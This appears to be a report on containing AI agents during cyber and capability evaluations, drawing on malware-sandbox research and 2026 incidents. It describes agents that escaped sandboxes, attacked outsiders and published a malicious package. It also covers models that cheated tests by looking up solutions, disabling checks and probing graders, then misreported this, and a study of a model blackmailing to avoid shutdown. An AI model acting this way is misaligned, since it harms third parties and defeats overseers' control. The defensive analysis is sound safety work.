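### Malware that changed its plan when the network failed

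Blocking traffic can also reveal behaviour that does not appear under open access. In *Understanding the Prevalence and Use of Alternative Plans in Malware*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2011) broke parts of the network to see what malware would do next.

When a specimen looked up its controller's name, the system could reply that the name did not exist. When the specimen tried to connect to an address, the system could break off the connection. The specimen might then try again, wait, give up, or contact somewhere new. The researchers were looking for the last of these, because it meant the specimen had a back-up plan.

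The researchers designed six ways of breaking the network. One let the first name lookup succeed and blocked lookups of any other name, because malware often starts with a harmless lookup to check its connection. Another blocked every name except those of 1,000 popular websites. Three more let one, two or three connections finish before breaking the rest, so that a program that only downloaded other malware could do so first. The sixth broke connections to every address not on a list of trusted ones.

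For comparison, another copy of each specimen ran without this interference. All the copies ran at the same time because the criminals might otherwise have changed their servers between runs. A specimen had a back-up plan if it contacted more distinct names or addresses when the network seemed broken than when it worked.

About 17% of the 2,191 specimens did so, each revealing an average of three extra domain names and two extra addresses. In a longer, three-week study, the method uncovered 161,000 domain names and more than three million addresses, over 95% of which never appeared on public blacklists.

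The apparent conflict with Deng and colleagues' result arises because the two studies measured different things. Deng and colleagues counted flows with partial access and with none, while Nadji and colleagues counted new destinations on a working network and on a partly broken one. The malware in Nadji and colleagues' study could often finish its first steps, and it switched to its backup behavior only when a later step failed.

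AI agents also change their plans when a route closes, as an OpenAI model did when its proxy failed. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent responds to obstacles can learn a lot from a closed network. In a capability test, however, the agent may spend hours looking for a way out instead of attacking its target.

### Why Botlab stopped analysing new specimens

Botlab's researchers decided they could not safely get the realism they wanted. Their system gave each new spam program enough outside access to exchange messages with its controllers, which was necessary to identify its botnet.

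Even those messages might have harmed outsiders. Nobody could rule this out for a new specimen without first understanding how its botnet worked, and the researchers were running the specimen to find that out.

So the Botlab researchers stopped analysing new specimens. They kept running some existing ones but let each contact only the control server it was then using, so Botlab would lose track of a botnet when its server moved. They stopped studying the Storm botnet altogether because its machines talked to many others.

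GQ's researchers faced the same problem but continued because they thought they could still tell control traffic from attack traffic. Each group's decision was reasonable given what it believed about its traffic. When an AI agent has general web access, its harmful and harmless traffic can look the same, so Botlab's more cautious view fits that case better.

### The argument for connecting AI agents

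AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that they would match a capable human attacker. The second reason is better, because an evaluator can supply tools in advance. Human attackers read about newly discovered flaws, search for leaked passwords and study the people they plan to deceive, and nobody can copy all the information they use into a test network.

The 2026 incidents started a wider argument about this. In August, Insurance Journal reported that security specialists were debating whether to connect sandboxes to the internet, after a generation of keeping them isolated. Some argued that isolating a model could hide what it can do.

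Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argued that testers are obliged to find out what models can do, so they must bring them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular has an interest in the debate because it sells such tests and its own mistakes had let models reach real companies. The argument still deserves an answer, because an evaluation that underestimates a model could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards.

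Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said that models were already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that "the damage is done". This is a poor reason to keep testing there, because each new test can harm someone who was unaffected by the earlier ones.

Neither argument shows how much capability a closed test misses. To measure that, an evaluator could adapt Deng and colleagues' experiment by running the same model on the same range many times with internet access and many times without it. AISI's July test could not measure this because it compared two ranges and allowed internet access on both. AISI has since said that testers will have to actively justify internet access. A measured difference in results would justify it much better than a general appeal to realism.

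### Looking up the answer

Open internet access can make a model look more capable than it is. Many hacking challenges come from past competitions, and contestants publish their solutions. An agent that finds one can submit the flag without breaking into anything.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in late 2025, call this "solution contamination". They distinguish it from "grader gaming", in which an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for both. The table gives the share of transcripts in which an agent succeeded by cheating. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed cases.

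| Test | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | They searched the internet for flags and published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | They looked at or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | They disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | They crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

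Looking up answers was therefore rare in CAISI's tests, and cutting off the internet would not have stopped the most common form of cheating. But a low average can hide differences between models. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases from OpenAI's GPT-5, one from OpenAI's o3, and none from the other models it tested. Agents that are better at searching gain more from looking up answers, which makes comparisons between models less fair.

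The software repair cases also show that a closed network can leak answers. Some agents found the solution by installing a newer version of the program they were supposed to fix. A local copy of a package registry could contain that version too, so whoever builds the copy should leave out anything published after the flaw was repaired.

More recent models try to cheat more often than CAISI's figures might suggest. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports that every model tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests without being prompted. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's, which include only successes.

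One common way agents cheated was by searching online for solutions. They also attacked systems that were not their targets and probed the evaluation software for answers, neither of which necessarily requires the internet. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends on training methods as well as ability.

In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service, and tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems from there. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The case was a clear warning about open access, and AISI published it four days before its agents began acting against outsiders in the July incident.

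Evaluators can discard runs in which an agent cheated, but they have to find them first. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it too. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which takes time, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected those results. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

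Whether a search counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A real attacker would look up a known flaw in a company's software, so an agent that does the same is showing a useful skill. Looking up a published solution is different, because no real company's network comes with one. The risk that an agent will find a solution is greatest for old public challenges and smallest for a new private range. But if there is no solution to find, an agent may target the scoring system or the test's other materials, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

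### What agents do when they recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured this by asking models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools.

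A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which belief the model expressed, so something else may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. But a difference that large is reason to doubt a good result from a test that the model could easily recognise.

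Newer agents in hacking tests have shown the opposite problem. Mythos 5, for instance, attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Recognising a test can therefore make some models behave better but give others an excuse to behave worse. AISI found mixed results when it examined whether its own agents had understood that their July actions were real.

A closed network gives an agent some obvious clues that it is being tested, such as missing websites and failed connections. Open access removes these clues but lets the agent investigate who is running the test, as the OpenClaw agent did when it identified AISI. An evaluator therefore can't assume that open access makes a test more convincing.

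These findings matter most for tests of conduct. An evaluator who suspects that an agent is holding back in a capability test should investigate that directly, since connecting the agent to the internet would not show whether it is holding back.

### Zero Energy: high capability in a closed range

Zero Energy, the range AISI reported on in December 2026, provides the strongest evidence against the claim that closed tests hide capability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), internet access was off throughout. That fits the stricter controls AISI adopted after July.

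AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find and exploit a route through a company network in which nobody had planted one. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research and had separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security.

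Each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many hacking tools. The machine was connected to the company's network, but the agent had no login. AISI told the agent to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section, and gave it no other help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
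| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the computing infrastructure ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer.

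Twelve successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about the exact success rate. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still solve all 12 about once in 20 such tests (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), though even a 78% success rate would show very high capability.

The agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. As models get better at making up for missing tools, a closed network limits them less, although it may still hold back weaker models. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Internet access might also have helped.

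The closed network also made the result easier to interpret. The machines had security updates only from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Because the agent had no internet access, it couldn't look up flaws that software makers had announced since those updates. It had to rely on what it already knew or could discover, which makes the result better evidence of original research.

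A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had intended. It let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside the company's network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but it is much weaker evidence that they could get one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

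Other differences from a real company had more to do with simulation than with internet access. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The network was small and had automatic protection, but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It had no real users who could be deceived or make mistakes. It also had no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today.

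The lack of cloud services points to a bias that could affect closed ranges in general. A company's own servers are fairly easy to reproduce inside a sealed network, but another company often runs its email and login services. A tester then has to imitate those services, get the owner's permission to use them or leave them out. If testers usually leave them out, they will learn most about attacks on networks where companies host their own services, which are becoming less common.

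AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more effort or better tools might have improved the models' performance. This is true of their abilities on this range, but they could succeed less often against a real company, where someone might be watching.

### Which questions a closed test can answer

Success in a closed test is stronger evidence of what an agent can do than failure is of what it can't. If an agent solves a range without the internet, it has the skills required, provided it did not cheat and the range worked as intended. If it fails, it may have lacked only a tool or a web page that any attacker could have found.

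| Question | Can a closed test answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent break into this network with the tools supplied? | Yes | Everything that affects the result is inside the test |
| Can it discover flaws without looking them up? | Yes, and better than an open test | The agent cannot find a published answer |
| Would it still fail if it had internet access? | Only in part | Missing information may have caused the failure |
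| Would it attack outsiders if it could? | Only in part | Stand-ins reveal attempts, but the agent may think the setting is fake |
| Would real maintainers, staff or customers fall for its deception? | No | The result depends on what real people do |
| Would a real company notice and stop it? | No, unless real defenders take part | An automatic defence responds differently from a security team |
| Could it use what is on the internet today against a real organisation? | No | A copy leaves things out and soon becomes outdated |

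Evaluators can often estimate how internet access would affect an agent's success rate without connecting the agent, by recording everything it tried to fetch and examining the failed runs. Suppose an agent solves *s* of *n* runs, and in *m* of the failed runs it asked for something useful that the evaluator had not supplied. Its success rate with that material would lie roughly between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *m*)/*n*. If it solved 20 of 50 runs and lacked something useful in 6 others, the range would be 40% to 52%. The evaluator could add the missing items and rerun those tasks to find where in that range the rate falls.

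This estimate will be too low if the agent knows it is offline and never asks. The evaluator can address this by telling the agent to list whatever it would have looked up. The estimate also leaves out information the agent would have found by chance. But if *m* is close to zero, an evaluator has little reason to think opening the connection would change the result.

Real people's reactions are harder to replace. A closed test could have shown that AISI's agent would try to get malicious code into a software project, but not that the maintainer would refuse it. Testing an unwitting maintainer exposes a stranger to the attack, so evaluators who need to know how people would react should recruit participants who consent.

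## Which controls each kind of evaluation needs

Most tests can run without internet access, because copies of software and web pages give the agent what it needs. Access is justified only if it improves the result enough, compared with using copies, to outweigh the expected harm to people who have not agreed to take part. Few hacking tests meet that condition. Tests without internet access still need different amounts of protection, because a model that only answers written questions can do far less damage than an agent with hacking tools and no misuse filter.

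### Weighing information against harm

The comparison is between two versions of the same test. Let *A* be the value of what the evaluator would learn with internet access, *S* the value of what it would learn with stand-ins, and *H* the expected harm to third parties. Access is justified only if:

*A* − *S* > *H*

Evaluators can easily overestimate the gain from an open test if they compare it with no test, or with a closed test that gives the agent no substitute for the internet.

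Information from an evaluation is useful only if it could change what somebody does, such as which safeguards a developer puts on a model. Closed tests can produce such information. After two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reports. Learning that the same models work faster with a search engine would probably have added little. Internet access is more useful when a model fails, because a developer might otherwise relax safeguards on a model that would have succeeded with one web page.

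The expected harm is:

*H* = *n*(*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …)

Here *n* is the number of runs, each *p* is the chance that one run causes a particular kind of harm, and each *h* is the size of that harm. An evaluator knows *n* and can roughly estimate each *p* from past tests, but can do little more than guess each *h*.

The inequality also lets a gain to one person make up for a loss to another. The developer and the public get the information, while a software maintainer or the owner of a small website suffers the harm and has no say. Meeting the condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a test to go ahead. Someone who does not need the result should estimate *H*, and the evaluator should seek consent wherever possible. A company that agrees to be attacked is no longer a third party, so the only third-party harm left is what spills over to others.

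AISI's July test almost certainly would not have justified giving its agents internet access, because the access added almost nothing. The targets were all inside the ranges, and AISI could have supplied the tools that the agents needed to download. AISI also wanted to match a human attacker's resources, but the test compared an old range with a new one, and that comparison would still have been valid if neither had internet access.

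### What AISI's figures imply for 20 runs

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. If every run has that chance and no run affects another, the chance of at least one such run in a batch of 20 is:

1 − (1 − 0.082)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The average batch would contain 1.6 of them. An evaluator who planned 20 similar runs with open access should therefore have expected trouble.

The runs were not alike, however. The table applies the same formula to each group of models.

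| Models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 44% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Anywhere from 0 to about 74% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 82% |

The range for the other five models is wide because 44 clean runs are weak evidence. Even if the true incident rate were 6.6% per run, 44 runs would have a one in 20 chance of producing no incidents, and a batch of 20 runs would have about a 74% chance of producing at least one. A new model has no record, so its evaluator should not assume that it will behave like the best of the old ones.

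The runs also affected one another, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. Such clustering makes bad batches rarer but worse. If all 20 runs in a batch always behaved the same way, the chance of any trouble would fall to 8.2%, but all 20 agents in a bad batch would act against outsiders. The average would still be 1.6 agents per batch. Some of the 10 runs might have gone as intended if the agents had been unable to share anything, so the 8.2% may be too high for an evaluator who keeps runs apart.

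These percentages don't measure how bad an incident would be. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 each waste 10 hours of people's work and the other one wastes 100,000 hours. These numbers are invented, but a malicious change to a widely used program could waste on the order of 100,000 hours. The average loss is about 1,010 hours per incident. An evaluator who has seen ten incidents has a 90% chance of having seen only small ones, and in that case would estimate the average at 10 hours, about a hundredth of the true figure.

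An evaluator should consider the worst plausible result of each kind of outside access before the average result. Uploading to a public software registry can harm any number of strangers, so no test should permit it, however rarely agents have misused it. The worst plausible result of downloading one named file is much less serious.

Making fewer runs reduces exposure a little, but closing the route reduces it far more. With 10 runs instead of 20, the chance of at least one incident falls from 82% to 57%. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and ends it where they are already precise enough, which saves money and reduces exposure.

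### How guidance and practice have changed

AISI now keeps internet access off in agentic cyber tests unless there is a specific reason to turn it on. It has also added checks that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

AISI already had a scheme that could have drawn attention to the danger of open access. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, divides isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model can use and whether it can run code, host isolation stops it from escaping to the host computer, and network isolation controls what it can contact. The July test had good host isolation but almost no network isolation.

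The toolkit includes software for running containers, large groups of containers that start and stop on demand, and virtual machines. AISI recommended virtual machines for high-risk tests, but that advice needs strengthening now that an OpenAI agent has escaped from an up-to-date virtual machine in Dinaburg's experiment. The toolkit's method for choosing how much isolation each evaluation needs is still sound. A technical lead and a senior person responsible for the risk decide together.

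The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests in which an agent has tools, credentials, network access or the ability to run code, as well as tests with reduced safeguards. The Directorate says operators should restrict the agent's access, be able to isolate systems or stop the test, and test their emergency shutdown in advance. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

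AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, covers training as well as evaluation, as Daws (2026) notes in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. It is right to include training, because the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack began with a spreadsheet task in a training run. AISI is not trying to impose requirements, and developers who ignore the practices currently face no penalty from it, but it hopes the practices could later inform formal standards.

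OpenAI made larger changes than the other companies. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it slowed the growth of its models, paused one kind of training and held back its largest planned run of that kind while it added protections. By late October, OpenAI had built its offline environments and resumed frontier training.

Irregular now plans to check its invented company names before every run and is setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

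### The case for an air gap

Some security specialists want to go further and use an air gap, which means running the test on computers with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that an ordinary sandbox is no longer enough because agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment until they reach the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl thought developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation as part of their responsibility to everyone else.

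The argument for physically disconnecting the network is strong because disconnection leaves no software to attack. Every firewall and proxy is a program that may contain a flaw, and OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. This objection applies as much to a gateway with no outside route as to an air gap, and the Zero Energy result has weakened it.

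A stronger objection to disconnecting the whole system is that an outside tester normally cannot do it. The most capable models run on large groups of specialised computers, which usually belong to the developer or a cloud provider, and the tester sends requests to the model over the internet. The developer could copy the model to a sealed facility at the tester's premises, but somebody could then steal it from there too. A developer that tests its own model avoids the problem but has to reserve expensive hardware.

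A tester can get much of the benefit by disconnecting the sandbox from the network and leaving one narrow link to the model. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, suits this arrangement because it runs outside the sandbox, passes the model's commands in and returns the output. The sandbox therefore needs no network connection of its own.

The agent could still try to attack Inspect through the output. AISI raised this possibility in 2025 and said it was considering defences. The tester can limit the damage by placing Inspect behind a gateway that permits connections only to the model's address. An agent that took over Inspect would then have to break into the model's service or the gateway to reach anyone outside.

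An air gap also requires staff to carry software in and results out, and they may put off security updates because installing them is a nuisance. It does not keep agents in different runs apart, either. OpenAI lists communication across supposedly isolated tasks among the problems its red-teaming agents found. A physical air gap makes most sense for a developer testing its strongest unreleased models with the filters off. Most other evaluators would do better to spend the money on a separate gateway and people to watch it.

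### Requirements for five kinds of test

The table below is an original synthesis, not an official standard. Starting with ordinary agent tasks, each kind of test needs the controls in its own row plus all those in the rows above. The last row is an exception because it loosens the ban on outside connections.

| Kind of test | Egress rule | Permitted services | Limits | Stand-ins | Monitoring | Pre-run checks | Approval |
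|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test without tools | No network access | None | Number of questions and length of answers | None | Saved transcripts | Confirm that built-in search and code tools are off | Test lead |
| Ordinary agent task | Default deny, with no exceptions | A fixed package mirror and a name server with a fixed list | No outside connections, and a cap on running time | Copies of any websites the task uses | An alert and automatic pause at the first outside attempt | Probe every route out, and solve the task once by the intended route | Test lead, using a set-up that security staff have approved |
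| Cyber task, misuse filters on | A separate gateway enforces the block | Fresh copies for each run | Low connection caps at the gateway, in case the block fails | All targets | A live monitor that has a list of permitted targets | Search for real matches to invented names | Security lead |
| Cyber task, misuse filters off | A further block that fails independently | Only what the task cannot do without | The fewest runs that answer the question | Registries and simulated people, if the test covers conduct | Staff on duty who can stop every run | A timed shutdown drill, and an attack on the boundary by another agent | A senior person who does not need the result, and the developer |
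| Test that needs the live internet | Default deny, except for listed request types to listed sites | Outside services whose owners have agreed, through an inspecting proxy | Small caps per agent, per destination and in total | Everything except the part under study | Approval of each action that sends data, before it leaves | A closed run that shows what is missing | A reviewer from another organisation |

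Most of these requirements have support both from honeynet practice and from something that went wrong in 2026.

| Requirement | Support from honeynets and malware farms | Support from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny | GQ's operators began every policy by blocking all traffic | AISI's agents used open access against real people |
| Services with no route out | GQ's name servers could query the internet, which left a possible way out | OpenAI's agents got out through the package service |
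| Independent blocks | GQ had a separate safety filter | Nothing stood behind Irregular's open connection |
| Connection caps | The honeywall's limits stopped scans and floods | An OpenAI agent overloaded nobody outside, but its peers crashed an internal service |
| Stand-ins | GQ's mail sink received spam meant for strangers | Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a real registry |
| Live monitoring | The Honeynet Project called for constant supervision | AISI's agents acted against outsiders for about three days before anyone noticed |
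| Boundary tests | Operators sent test connections through the honeywall | One such test would have revealed Irregular's mistake |
| A solvable task | No close equivalent | Impossible or misconfigured tasks preceded the AISI and OpenAI incidents |
| Independent approval | The Honeynet Project left the decision to each operator, a weakness in its doctrine | OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days after confirming that agents had taken over its package service |

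The crash of OpenAI's package service shows that caps should cover internal services as well as outside connections.

Even the knowledge test can leak, because some models come with a web search tool that runs on the developer's servers, where its requests never pass through the tester's gateway. The tester has to turn the tool off in the request to the model, then confirm that it is off by asking for something that only a live search could find.

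Ordinary tasks need strict rules too, because an agent may look for a way out even when its task doesn't involve hacking. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) gives the background to the September case in which an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot through a name server. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned useless results and the sandbox blocked the main search engines. Monitoring flagged the run within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

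That case supports several entries in the table. A name server with a fixed list of answers would have closed the route. A shutdown drill might have exposed the faulty stop. According to Zinner, OpenAI also had a detector for suspicious name lookups but had configured it to ignore the environment where this run took place. A pre-run check should therefore set off each alarm in the same environment the agent will use.

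The same ban on outside connections applies to cyber tests whether the misuse filters are on or off. Filters may block a request for attack code, but many harmful acts, such as opening an account under a false name, don't look like attacks. When the filters are on, an evaluator can assign fewer staff and require a lower level of approval, because the agent is less likely to get far before someone notices.

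### Tests that need the live internet

Some questions depend on the internet as it is today. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether an agent could find a company's leaked passwords and use them to break in. The company can consent to the attack, but the websites that hold the passwords have not agreed to be part of the test, and the agent may stray into other companies' systems.

The evaluator can reduce the risk by splitting the job between two agents. The first searches for public information through a read-only proxy, with no hacking tools and no way to log in anywhere. Staff review what it finds and copy the relevant parts into a closed network, where the second agent uses them to attack a replica of the company's systems. If the attacking agent needs more information, staff pass its request to the searching agent.

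Using separate agents for searching and attacking is slower than using a single agent with a browser, and it cannot measure how well one agent would move between the two tasks. But it keeps the ability to attack separate from the internet connection. The searching agent could still leak data through the addresses it requests, so it should not have any secret data.

Requiring approval from another organisation will annoy evaluators who work to tight deadlines, such as Irregular, so the reviewer can approve a configuration in advance, including its list of sites, its limits and its stop procedure. The evaluator can then use it until something in it changes. A more capable model counts as a change, because AISI's mistake was to keep a decision it had made for weaker models.

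Restarting after an incident needs fresh approval too. Zinner asks whether a developer that has lost control of an agent should decide alone when it is safe to try again. The developer knows its systems best but also has the most to gain from an early restart. An outside reviewer should at least see the evidence before the decision, including test results showing that the old route is closed and that the stop now works.

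### What the developer and the tester should each verify

Before the Irregular incidents, neither the developer nor the outside tester had made sure that the connection was closed. Developers and outside testers need to agree in writing on who does which checks, and assign some checks to both.

The tester controls the network, so it should:

- probe the boundary from inside a sandbox just before the runs begin, and send the developer the results
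- check every invented name, address and package
- confirm that the task has a solution that stays within the rules
- stop a trial run and time how long it takes for all traffic to cease.

The developer controls the model, so it should:

- compare what the prompt tells the model about its network access with the tester's results
- turn off any built-in tools that run on its own servers
- restrict the unfiltered version to named accounts, and set a date when that access ends
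- tell the tester about any earlier escapes or attempts to deceive people.

When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor the test independently. It receives every request to the model, so it can check the agent's commands even if the tester's monitor fails. The tester may object that this lets the developer see a private test and train future models on it. The two could agree that an automatic monitor reads the transcripts, that a person reads them only if the monitor raises an alert, and that the developer deletes them after a fixed time.

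Whoever runs the monitor has to watch the whole run, because Irregular found that its incidents usually came late, often after hundreds of steps. A monitor that sampled only the start of each run would have missed most of them.

Both sides also need a deadline for reporting incidents to each other. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI says AISI informed it on 3 August, six days later. In the meantime, other testers could have been running the same model with similar access. A short warning on the day of discovery would let the developer pause those tests, and the details could follow.

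OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets stopping conditions. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, had already consulted 39 experts on the risks of outside access to advanced models. Its "Access–Risk Matrix" relates kinds of access to their risks. Its workshops ended in December 2025, before the 2026 incidents, so users should check whether the matrix gives enough weight to harm that an agent causes on its own.

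### What small evaluators can afford

Containment costs burden small evaluators most, because much of the expense is the same for ten runs as for ten thousand. Before its first run, a group needs a gateway, a package mirror, a monitor and somebody who understands them. Large developers can spread these costs over far more work, but containment affects them too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions slower training among the effects at OpenAI.

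Public evaluators have very different budgets. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because the British one is not for a single year. University groups and charities will often have less than either.

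Staffing is likely to be the hardest part. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness. A group of five cannot do that and also run evaluations. It can instead pause its agents whenever nobody is watching, by saving each virtual machine's state and resuming it the next morning. A run of 15 hours, roughly the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, would then take two working days. Honeynet operators could not do this, because an intruder would have noticed that the machine had stopped.

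Free software removes some of the other costs. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. In June 2026 it also released an engineering playbook for anyone from a researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation building a platform. Small groups can use public AI models to look for mistakes in their own settings, as AISI did on its research platform in an exercise it published on 7 July. That kind of search finds accidental mistakes, so it would not necessarily have prevented the incident later that month, because AISI had turned on internet access deliberately.

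Several evaluators could also share a test centre. World Wide Technology, an American technology supplier, told Alspach that customers can already test AI models and AI hacking tools at its centre without exposing live systems. The company has an interest in saying so, but the idea is sensible because one well-staffed centre could provide the gateway, the mirror and round-the-clock supervision to groups that could not afford them separately.

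A shared centre can also spread mistakes among its customers, as Irregular's customers discovered. It should give each customer a separate network and separate credentials, and let customers probe the boundary themselves instead of relying on the centre's assurances. It should also pay outsiders to attack the shared parts, because a flaw in the common gateway would expose every test.

A small group that cannot afford any of these controls can still do useful work. Knowledge tests need no sandbox, and many ordinary agent tasks can run on a single disconnected computer if the model is small enough to run there too. Unfiltered hacking tests of the strongest models need controls that are staffed and tested. A group that cannot provide them should use a shared centre or leave those tests to others, because a small budget does not reduce the risk to outsiders.
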